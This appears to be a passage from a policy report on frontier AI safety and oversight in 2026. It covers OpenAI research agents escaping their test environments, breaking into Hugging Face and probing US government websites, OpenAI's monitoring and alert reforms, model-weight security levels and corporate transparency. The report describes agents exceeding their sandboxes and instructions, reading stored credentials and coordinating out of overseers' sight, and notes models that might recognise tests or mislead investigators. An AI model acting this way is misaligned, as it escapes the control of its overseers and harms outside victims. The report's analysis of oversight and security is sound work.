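OpenAI therefore had a model that nobody knew how to make reliably safe, but it had enough information and tools to stop that model before it reached another company, and it failed to. That failure is encouraging in one way, because a company can repair its alert system in weeks, whereas a missing scientific method may take years to find. It is also worrying, because OpenAI made these mistakes while testing hacking skills, when it had every reason to expect an agent to attack something, and other loss-of-control problems may give less warning.

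### Was OpenAI's response good enough?

Much of what OpenAI did after 20 July supports its claim to take safety seriously. It told Hugging Face and then the public within about a day of making the link. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, and published a 38-page technical report. It also delayed valuable training while it strengthened its systems. The company said the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

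A sceptic can answer that OpenAI had little choice but to admit its part in the attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier and, according to The Decoder, an AI news site, had already contacted the FBI. It had also found an OpenAI address in its records. OpenAI's prompt disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if nobody else had been investigating.

OpenAI's disclosures about May and June are better evidence of its honesty. The company revealed that its staff had seen agents on the internet seven weeks before the attack, and that the on-call team had let a test continue. Outsiders had no other way to learn these facts, which make the company look worse. But OpenAI disclosed them late. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally and mentioned neither warning, though it did call those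 findings preliminary.

The outside investigation is valuable, but it can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of a model for their analysis. OpenAI showed them more than 1,000 unredacted records of agents' work, most of which had small gaps, and invited them back twice when they needed more data. But OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting and the attack on its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from what they published. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies from the review. Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its managers knew.

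The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They acknowledge they can't rule out that the model misled them.

OpenAI also took longer than one would hope to find everywhere the model was running, and a company can't fully control a model without knowing that. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it shut down another version that was still getting a small amount of use.

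On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, the company said that the SEC information was public and that it had found no use of SEC credentials or changes to the agency's systems. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the access was unauthorised, took place during the summer and, according to the agencies, exposed no private data. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an attempt on the Education Department as attempted hacking, which sounds more serious.

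These visits seem to have done little harm, and OpenAI found them because it kept reviewing its agents' past behaviour. It disclosed them 66 days after its first announcement about Hugging Face and 30 days after its technical report. The report was about Hugging Face, so leaving them out didn't make it false. But anyone who read it in August as a full account of where OpenAI's agents had been that summer would have been wrong, and OpenAI itself may not yet have known about the other visits.

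The record shows that OpenAI was much better at explaining its failure afterwards than at acting on the warnings beforehand. But none of this makes it the least trustworthy of the leading companies. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got beyond their test environments in 2026, and a company that investigates thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't.

### What OpenAI changed

In October, METR published Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), a review that reported gaps in the internal monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

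OpenAI had already begun to rebuild its defences in July. It removed the shared software from its research sandboxes and put several independent barriers between high-risk tests and the internet, so that breaking through one should no longer be enough to get online. During tests and reinforcement learning, monitors must now read the reasoning of every model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the Astra class, this applies to all work with tools.

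The new rule for responding to alerts deals most directly with what went wrong in June, when staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The most serious alerts now reach someone at any hour, and the people on call can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Suppose stopping a test for a day costs $200,000 and an escape would do $50 million of harm. Staff should then stop whenever they think the chance of an escape is greater than 1 in 250. But if $45 million of that harm would fall on other companies and OpenAI counted only its own $5 million, it would wait until the chance was above 1 in 25. A fixed rule for when to stop spares a tired engineer from having to make this calculation at night, and keeps them from favouring their employer.

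The escape of 20 September was an early trial of these changes. OpenAI's monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, whereas in July the alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Staff then took two and a half hours to stop the work, about five times as long as they should have if the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. The company had become much better at noticing an escape but had improved less at deciding how to respond. It is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

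OpenAI is also trying to change the models' behaviour. It now rewards them for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It has set limits on how much bad behaviour it will accept in training before it steps in. These measures address the missing knowledge, so they are the hardest to rely on. A month after announcing them, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was too willing to exceed its instructions.

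OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must be told about a warning and who may stop or restart a test. These changes will be the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would have to see how staff handle a warning that never becomes public. On 12 September Altman pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access might have been able to ask in June why the test was still running. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November, but argues that they don't provide the access Altman promised.

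## What companies keep secret and what outsiders can check

Companies keep most of the evidence about their frontier models private, so outside evaluators want the same access as employees. Some of this secrecy protects the public, and some mainly spares the company embarrassment. A company can cite security in either case, so outsiders need a way to tell the two apart.

### What companies withhold

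Keeping model weights and training methods secret protects a company's investment. It also protects the public, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But it prevents independent researchers from examining a proprietary model's network or checking what its developer trained it on, though they can send the model questions, as any customer can.

Companies also withhold dangerous findings. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private, and that they were working with the US government. The National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Publishing the full details at once would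 have helped criminals before anyone could replace the weak systems. But while the details stay secret, outside mathematicians can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

Secrecy about safety tests is harder to defend. If a company published the questions from a test on biological weapons, some readers might learn from them, and later models might see them in training, which would spoil the test. Neither worry applies to the number of tests a company ran and how many the model failed. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing any one test. A company that runs five independent tests and publishes only a pass will have at least one to publish about 97% of the time. If it had to publish all five results, they would all be passes only about 3% of the time.

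Keeping an incident secret briefly can protect victims while staff fix the vulnerability, but longer secrecy mostly protects the company and leaves other potential victims at risk. Other users of the software that OpenAI's agents broke through needed to know about its flaws, as did companies whose servers the agents might reach.

A company may also conceal that a model exists or how its staff use it. This secrecy preserves its lead over rivals, but legislators then write rules based only on public models. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned about the model because it escaped.

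### Could a trusted examiner see it?

If a company could show a secret to a trusted examiner without making it public, the danger of publication doesn't justify withholding it from the examiner, and a company that still refuses is probably protecting itself.

Keeping the cryptography findings from the public was easy to justify because the companies took them to the government, which could tell everyone to upgrade without explaining how to attack anything. Keeping model weights secret can also be justified, because an examiner can study a model on the company's own computers without taking a copy. A company has no similar justification for hiding a failed safety test from the public, its auditor and the government.

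A company may have honest reasons to refuse an examiner. It can reasonably turn away an organisation with poor security, because anyone who learns a secret might leak it. Independent experts are also scarce. *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Even before such a move, an examiner who hopes to be hired by a company has a reason to judge it leniently.

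The organizations that test AI models can also be secretive. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to release the framework.

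The critics have the stronger argument. Keeping the framework secret only stopped the public from judging whether the tests were any good, because companies that took part would know the framework and could prepare for the tests anyway. An examiner can keep a dangerous result confidential and still publish what it tested, whether the company gave it everything it asked for, and what it concluded.

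A company's progress towards its next model is an unusual secret, because it may be dangerous for rivals to learn it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Whether openness makes the race more dangerous overall depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. In the earlier results for two bitter enemies, the chance of disaster was the same whether each team knew only its own capability or its rival's as well. If skill mattered four times as much, the chance would be about 8% when each team knew only its own capability and about 23% when it also knew its rival's. A strong team that can't see its rival's capability is probably well ahead, so it has room to be careful.

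The effect can reverse when the teams are less hostile to each other. A confidential examiner avoids the problem by learning how far each company has progressed without telling the others.

### Who decides what outsiders learn

| Channel | Who chooses what it shows |
|---|---|
| System cards | The company |
| Tests by invited outsiders | The company and the testers, who agree on the scope |
| Tests by ordinary customers | The testers, but only for models they can use |
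| Incident reports | Legislators define an incident; the company first decides whether an event fits |
| Transparency and safety indexes | The index's staff choose the questions; companies supply most of the evidence |
| Whistleblowers | The employee, within the limits of contracts and the law |
| Court cases | The judge and the two sides, usually after someone has suffered harm |
| Securities filings | Regulators set the topics; the company writes the text |

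System cards are useful even though companies write these safety reports themselves and can leave things out without readers knowing. Critics who accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex relied partly on what the company admitted in its system card.

Testers invited by a company may see more than the public does, but the company sets the terms. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that companies can stop cooperating with the UK AI Security Institute at any time. If a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

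Outsiders can test a public model without an invitation from its developer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with the organisation's own test of whether models keep refusing when users try common jailbreaks. The index also checks that models answer harmless requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Developers can't control which results appear, but the index doesn't cover models that only employees can use.

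Courts can force companies to produce documents they would not otherwise publish. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made public the founders' early emails about who should control the company. But only someone with a legal claim can sue, and a settlement can end the case before the evidence becomes public.

Companies have a strong reason to be accurate in securities filings, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Outsiders know the details of the voting power held by Anthropic's founders from its filing. But filings are written for investors, so they contain much more about revenue than about failed safety tests. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish a filing like this.

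### Two indexes, and what they measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton designed it around 100 aspects of transparency, including how a company builds its model and how people use it. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 out of 100 in the latest edition, in December 2025, significantly lower than the year before. The researchers had also added companies and changed some indicators, so the fall doesn't only reflect greater secrecy.

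*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covered 13 companies. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored just 14 each. Stanford HAI found that neither had shared any information about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

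The differences may be partly due to who the companies sell to. Companies that sell only to other businesses were much more open, especially about how they had built their models. Unlike someone who downloads a chatbot, a bank can demand answers before it signs a contract.

Companies supplied much of the evidence about their own transparency. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The reports covered models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

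A company could earn a high transparency score by describing a reckless practice in full. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade the practices themselves. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

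Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that category, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed it.

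The order of the top companies is less informative than the low grades. OpenAI got its C before the attack on Hugging Face, and its grade might now be lower because of the attack or higher because of the company's reforms. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also depend on companies' dealings with campaigners. They measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open and still lose marks for disagreeing with that call.

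The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, which is a more basic problem. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and for the first time xAI did not respond. The institute says it couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index is therefore better for identifying companies that publish poor plans than companies that publish good plans and ignore them.

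### What employees can reveal

Employees can spot that kind of gap because they see what happens after a company publishes its plan. On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the freedom to speak about what they saw. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes their argument that companies knew a great deal about their systems' dangers and the weakness of their protections, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. The signatories also said companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, and didn't think unusual corporate structures were enough to change this.

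Under confidentiality agreements, staff could often raise a concern only with the company that had caused it. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks weren't yet illegal.

OpenAI went beyond confidentiality by asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised, dropped the practice and released former staff from the promise. Such a non-disparagement agreement badly fails the test of the trusted examiner, because it can forbid opinions that reveal no secrets.

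The signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They didn't demand the right to publish everything, and they accepted that staff should use this channel first once it existed. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and that it had to keep its technology from malicious actors. The risk from malicious actors is a good reason to protect technical details, but it doesn't explain why an employee shouldn't take a concern to a regulator. A hotline run by the company can't replace someone independent of it.

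Whistleblowers in California have had more protection since January 2026. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming may have to rely on older whistleblower laws, and the act doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

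A company's culture can also undo a decent policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The employees who told Mills about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models in November 2026 did so anonymously, which suggests that many still don't feel safe speaking openly.

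### What the law makes companies disclose

| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get | Is it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; summaries of risks from internal use | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Not until 1 January 2027 |
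| The EU's code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Full frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | Open for signature since 2025, but voluntary |

SB 53 requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights and who makes decisions, and to review those frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. The public will see little about incidents for now, because the state has until 2027 to begin publishing annual anonymised summaries, as Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains.

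The law is partly well designed. Companies tell state officials about risks from models that only employees use, but don't have to tell their competitors, which is how disclosure to a trusted examiner should work. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a large gap in California's AI safety law, SB 53. California said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI's agents could break into another company without OpenAI having to report it under that provision.

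*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for better laws later. By that standard the threshold is far too high, because near misses are the best evidence available before a disaster. OpenAI seems to have accepted that the law was too weak. It had opposed the law but asked for a tougher version in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

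The European code, by contrast, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to send the EU's AI Office much more information than they publish, so Europeans depend on officials to read it critically.

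### When disclosure isn't enough

Rost uses ideas from political theory to rate six ways of governing AI. Each gets a rating of strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, and companies' voluntary commitments do worst.

| Dimension | Question | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the public get reasons that those affected could reasonably accept? | Failing |
| Accountability | Must companies answer to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing |
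| Corrigibility | Can anyone outside correct or stop the system? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge a decision? | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Is authority at the lowest level that can use it effectively? | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Does protection survive if one part of it fails? | Failing |

Rost rates corrigibility as strained because companies do delay or restrict their own models, but no outside institution can force them to. Rost rates American regulation of medical devices that use AI as strong on both accountability and corrigibility. Regulators review the evidence before a device goes on sale and can recall it afterwards.

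The comparison doesn't show whether voluntary commitments do badly because the models are so capable or because companies wrote themselves weak rules. Rost admits this and that another analyst might have given different ratings. The claim that nobody outside verifies what companies report is now too strong, since METR and Redwood Research have both examined OpenAI's agents. But they did so by invitation and couldn't impose a penalty, so the accountability rating should perhaps rise, but only to "strained".

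Rost also distinguishes secrecy that disclosure can fix from two kinds of opacity that it can't. One arises when a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, so outsiders can't judge the company. This seems too pessimistic. Because xAI's limit for dishonesty and its model's score were both public, Gallagher could show that the company had released the model well over that limit, though she had no power to make xAI withdraw it.

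A model might also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost argues that even an evaluator with the weights and all the training logs might not know what such a model would do in real use. More documents from the company won't solve this, but records of what the model did before anyone thought to examine it may help. OpenAI showed Wijk and colleagues such records, but only for dates the company had chosen.

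## How well model weights and research secrets are guarded against theft

Keeping a model's weights secret protects the public only if the company can prevent their theft. A company can cut off a criminal who logs in with a customer's password, but not a thief who has copied the weights. The thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it without the company's oversight for as long as the copy exists.

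Heavy use would also be cheap. At RAND's (2024) estimated price for running a large model, $1 million would pay for at least 150 billion words. The copy would gradually fall behind the developer's newer models, which would limit the commercial damage more than the danger. A model that can break into well-protected computers keeps that skill when a better model comes out, although its targets may have fixed some of their flaws by then.

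### RAND's five levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, identifies 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Some attacks are purely digital, while others involve corrupting an employee, entering a building or tampering with equipment before the company receives it. Most have worked against real computer systems, and experts judged the rest feasible.

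RAND then graded attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five security levels to match:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Upper limit for such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
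| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company that reaches a given security level would probably stop most, but not all, of the attacks that level is meant to stop. The levels are also rough, since RAND treats them as points on a continuum and averaged its experts' opinions of what each kind of attacker could do.

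The budgets may be out of date, because AI now does some of the work that used to need experts. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Reaching a company's weights should require getting past further barriers, but three people with a strong model may now be able to do what RAND expected of a larger group. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, so it isn't clear which side gains more. Still, a company can't assume that meeting the 2024 SL3 standard would keep out criminals in 2026.

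Much of the protection comes from keeping fewer copies of the weights, storing them on a few closely monitored machines, and letting fewer people reach them. Most employees who use a model don't need to read the weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that let them run the model but not copy the weights.

The large size of model weights also helps protect them. A thief could send out a two-terabyte file in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the company limited the connection to one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, giving staff much longer to notice it. Answers to a few hundred employees would still get through, because text takes up little space. A service with many millions of customers needs a higher limit, so this protection is weaker for a public model. Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude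 Opus 4.

### A state against a company at SL3

The security level a company needs depends on both who the attacker is and how badly they want the model. Suppose a leading state wants a model held by a developer at SL3. The developer's defences should keep out hobbyists, lone professionals and most criminal gangs, and should usually stop an employee from stealing it. They can't be relied on against the state, even in a routine operation with 100 people and a year to prepare. If the state makes the theft a top priority, SL4 isn't enough either.

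The state can also choose among several companies. If four companies have similar models and each has an 80% chance of stopping the state's operation, which is generous for SL3, then a state that tries once at each has a 59% chance of getting at least one model (1 − 0.8⁴), assuming the results are independent. So excellent security at one company does little to protect the public if a rival with an equally dangerous model is careless.

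Reaching SL5 would change how a company works. RAND advised companies to start preparing completely isolated networks for training and research, along with special hardware that lets people use a model but not extract it. A researcher who now tests an idea from a laptop at home might have to travel to a guarded building and wait for approval to bring in new software. New equipment would take longer to arrive because someone would have to check where each part came from. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

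Isolation also makes a model harder to sell, because customers expect to reach it online at any hour. RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate it. An unreleased model is easier to isolate until the company wants its own engineers to use it for everyday work.

The slower pace can be worth accepting for a country, but perhaps not for the company. In an invented example, SL5 slows research by 20%, so the company loses 2.4 months of progress every year. Its country is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and without SL5 there is a 30% chance each year that a theft wipes out this lead. The expected loss from theft is also 2.4 months (30% of eight), so the country loses about as much either way. But SL5 is the worse option for the company, because a company that adopts it alone falls behind its domestic competitors, whereas a theft by a foreign state would hurt those competitors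 too. The company will therefore tend to choose weaker security than its country would want, unless its competitors have to meet the same standard.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she said was well below what they needed against China.

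Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, and Reuters couldn't independently verify the report. But an assessor without that access may miss weaknesses as well as defences, so the true level of security could be lower or higher than the rating.

The objection matters less to whether a state could get in, because Anthropic had largely answered that itself. Faisal recounts that in an August risk report, the company said its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It added that no frontier developer met that bar. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, and nobody involved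 seems to think it has reached SL4.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may help explain a rating below SL3, since RAND puts insiders at the same level as criminal gangs. It also raises the question of who counts as an insider. Anthropic uses data centres owned by other companies, including Google, one of its main rivals, so some of the people who could get near the machines do not work for Anthropic.

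*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and other forecasters published in April 2025, was slightly gloomier. Its fictional leading American company was still at SL2 in early 2026 and was working towards SL3. If the December ratings are right, the real companies have done about as well as this or a little better, but their models have also become much more attractive to thieves. Companies scored badly on their weight-security promise in Wang and colleagues' audit because they publish so little about it. For the same reason, outsiders can't say how quickly that security is improving.

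Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that what the companies spend on security doesn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Money may not be the main obstacle to better security. The companies could spend more: one per cent of Anthropic's $895 billion in future commitments would be almost $9 billion, about nine times what RAND allowed for the largest kind of state operation. But according to Mehta, Rosen said that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see, and that these measures could slow development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified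 information about threats, which the companies can't buy.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No company or government has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a proprietary frontier model. But by 2024 RAND knew of one model, or arguably two, that had leaked while ranking among the best in the world.

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own systems, because the developer had already given other people a copy. These leaks are better evidence about the danger of sharing weights than about the quality of a company's defences.

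The lack of a confirmed theft is only weakly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice the theft, and a state that succeeded would want to keep quiet. The company might keep quiet too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, reporting that executives had told staff and the board in April 2023 but hadn't told the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual, and the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

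If companies detected half of all thefts by states and disclosed half of those they detected, three in four thefts would stay secret. These figures are invented, but the law does little to make disclosure more likely. SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, the same threshold that allowed the attack on Hugging Face to go unreported. A Californian company could therefore lose its best model to a foreign state without having to report the theft under that provision.

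### Ideas are harder to lock up than files

The 2023 intruder took ideas, not weights. Stealing weights means moving terabytes of data, but a method that took a team a year to discover may fit in a short message. In RAND's later report on such algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways the insights can leak. For example, a visitor might see something on a screen, or a researcher might say too much to a friend.

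Such leaks can be extremely valuable to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months. If that pace continues, a rival whose methods are two years old needs eight times as much computing as the leader to get the same result. The rival could remove this disadvantage by stealing the newer methods, without buying more chips. It could also use those methods to train later models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But it would still have to pay for training, so stolen weights are more dangerous in the short run.

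Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for research insights, matched to the same five grades of attacker. The lowest two are basic precautions that many companies may already take. Level 3 adds formal rules about which information is sensitive, a programme for detecting insider threats, and divisions within the company's network. Levels 4 and 5 may require separate, shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

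These levels supplement the protection of weights rather than replace it, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But a company doesn't have to reach the same level for both. It might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means people know only what they need for their own work. If a company divides 1,000 researchers into 20 separate teams, a careless researcher can reveal only what one team knows, rather than all of the company's methods. But a team may then spend months on an approach that another has already tried and abandoned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for insights than for weights, because protecting insights means restricting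 ordinary conversation as well as access to a server.

Compartmentalisation could also make loss of control more likely. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, one team knew that agents had built a message board, but the leaders who restarted the tests didn't. Stricter rules about who may know what could cause more failures like this. A company that compartmentalises its research would need to exempt warnings about dangerous behaviour, so that they reach everyone who might have to act on them.

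The companies are still far from such strict separation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers got into Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat service, by exploiting flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz called this the scariest of the many hacks that autumn and noted that OpenAI depends on Slack too. A spy with the same access could have read whatever staff had discussed there, even without access to the weights.

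Some research findings are dangerous in themselves. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are mathematical results, so they are very easy to copy. According to Faisal, the National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If an adversary stole the results, replacing the weak systems would protect new messages but not the ones it had already collected.

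### Insiders

Ordinary security measures work less well against insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres to a personal account, while secretly involved with two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. He took no model weights, but the documents could have helped a competitor build the computers used to train AI models.

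Ding copied files for about a year, starting in 2022, and Google didn't discover it until late 2023. Google had far more experience of protecting secrets than a young AI company, so the case suggests that a patient insider could succeed elsewhere too. The conviction may deter other employees, but people will still remember the secrets they have read.

The October 2026 recording attempt at OpenAI remains an allegation. Recording a meeting or a screen doesn't require any file to leave the company's network, so software that looks for unusual copying won't detect it. A company can ban phones from certain rooms, but such bans are hard to enforce in an office where people expect to talk freely.

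AI agents are also becoming insiders. Employees give them access to source code and internal messages, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents read hundreds of entries in the system that held the company's passwords and keys. An agent trying to copy itself to another server would have to get past some of the same barriers as a spy, so guarding model weights helps protect against both theft and loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of model weights among the measures that can block harmful actions by the company's own models.

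To guard against espionage by states, OpenAI has reportedly begun hiring from the CIA, and Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, told reporters that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider gains if its customers believe this, but Ding's conviction for economic espionage makes it believable.

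Former intelligence officers should be better than software engineers at noticing when someone is trying to recruit an employee as a spy. Hiring them also brings the companies closer to the American government, which will worry people who don't trust that government with advanced AI. And they may bring habits from agencies that can require every employee to have a security clearance, which a commercial research company usually can't do.

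Vetting by nationality is the most contentious kind. Its supporters can point out that some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, for instance by threatening relatives at home, and that Ding is a Chinese citizen. But a blanket rule would exclude many of the field's best people. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied the Chinese economy. Many of those excluded would find work with a competitor, possibly in China.

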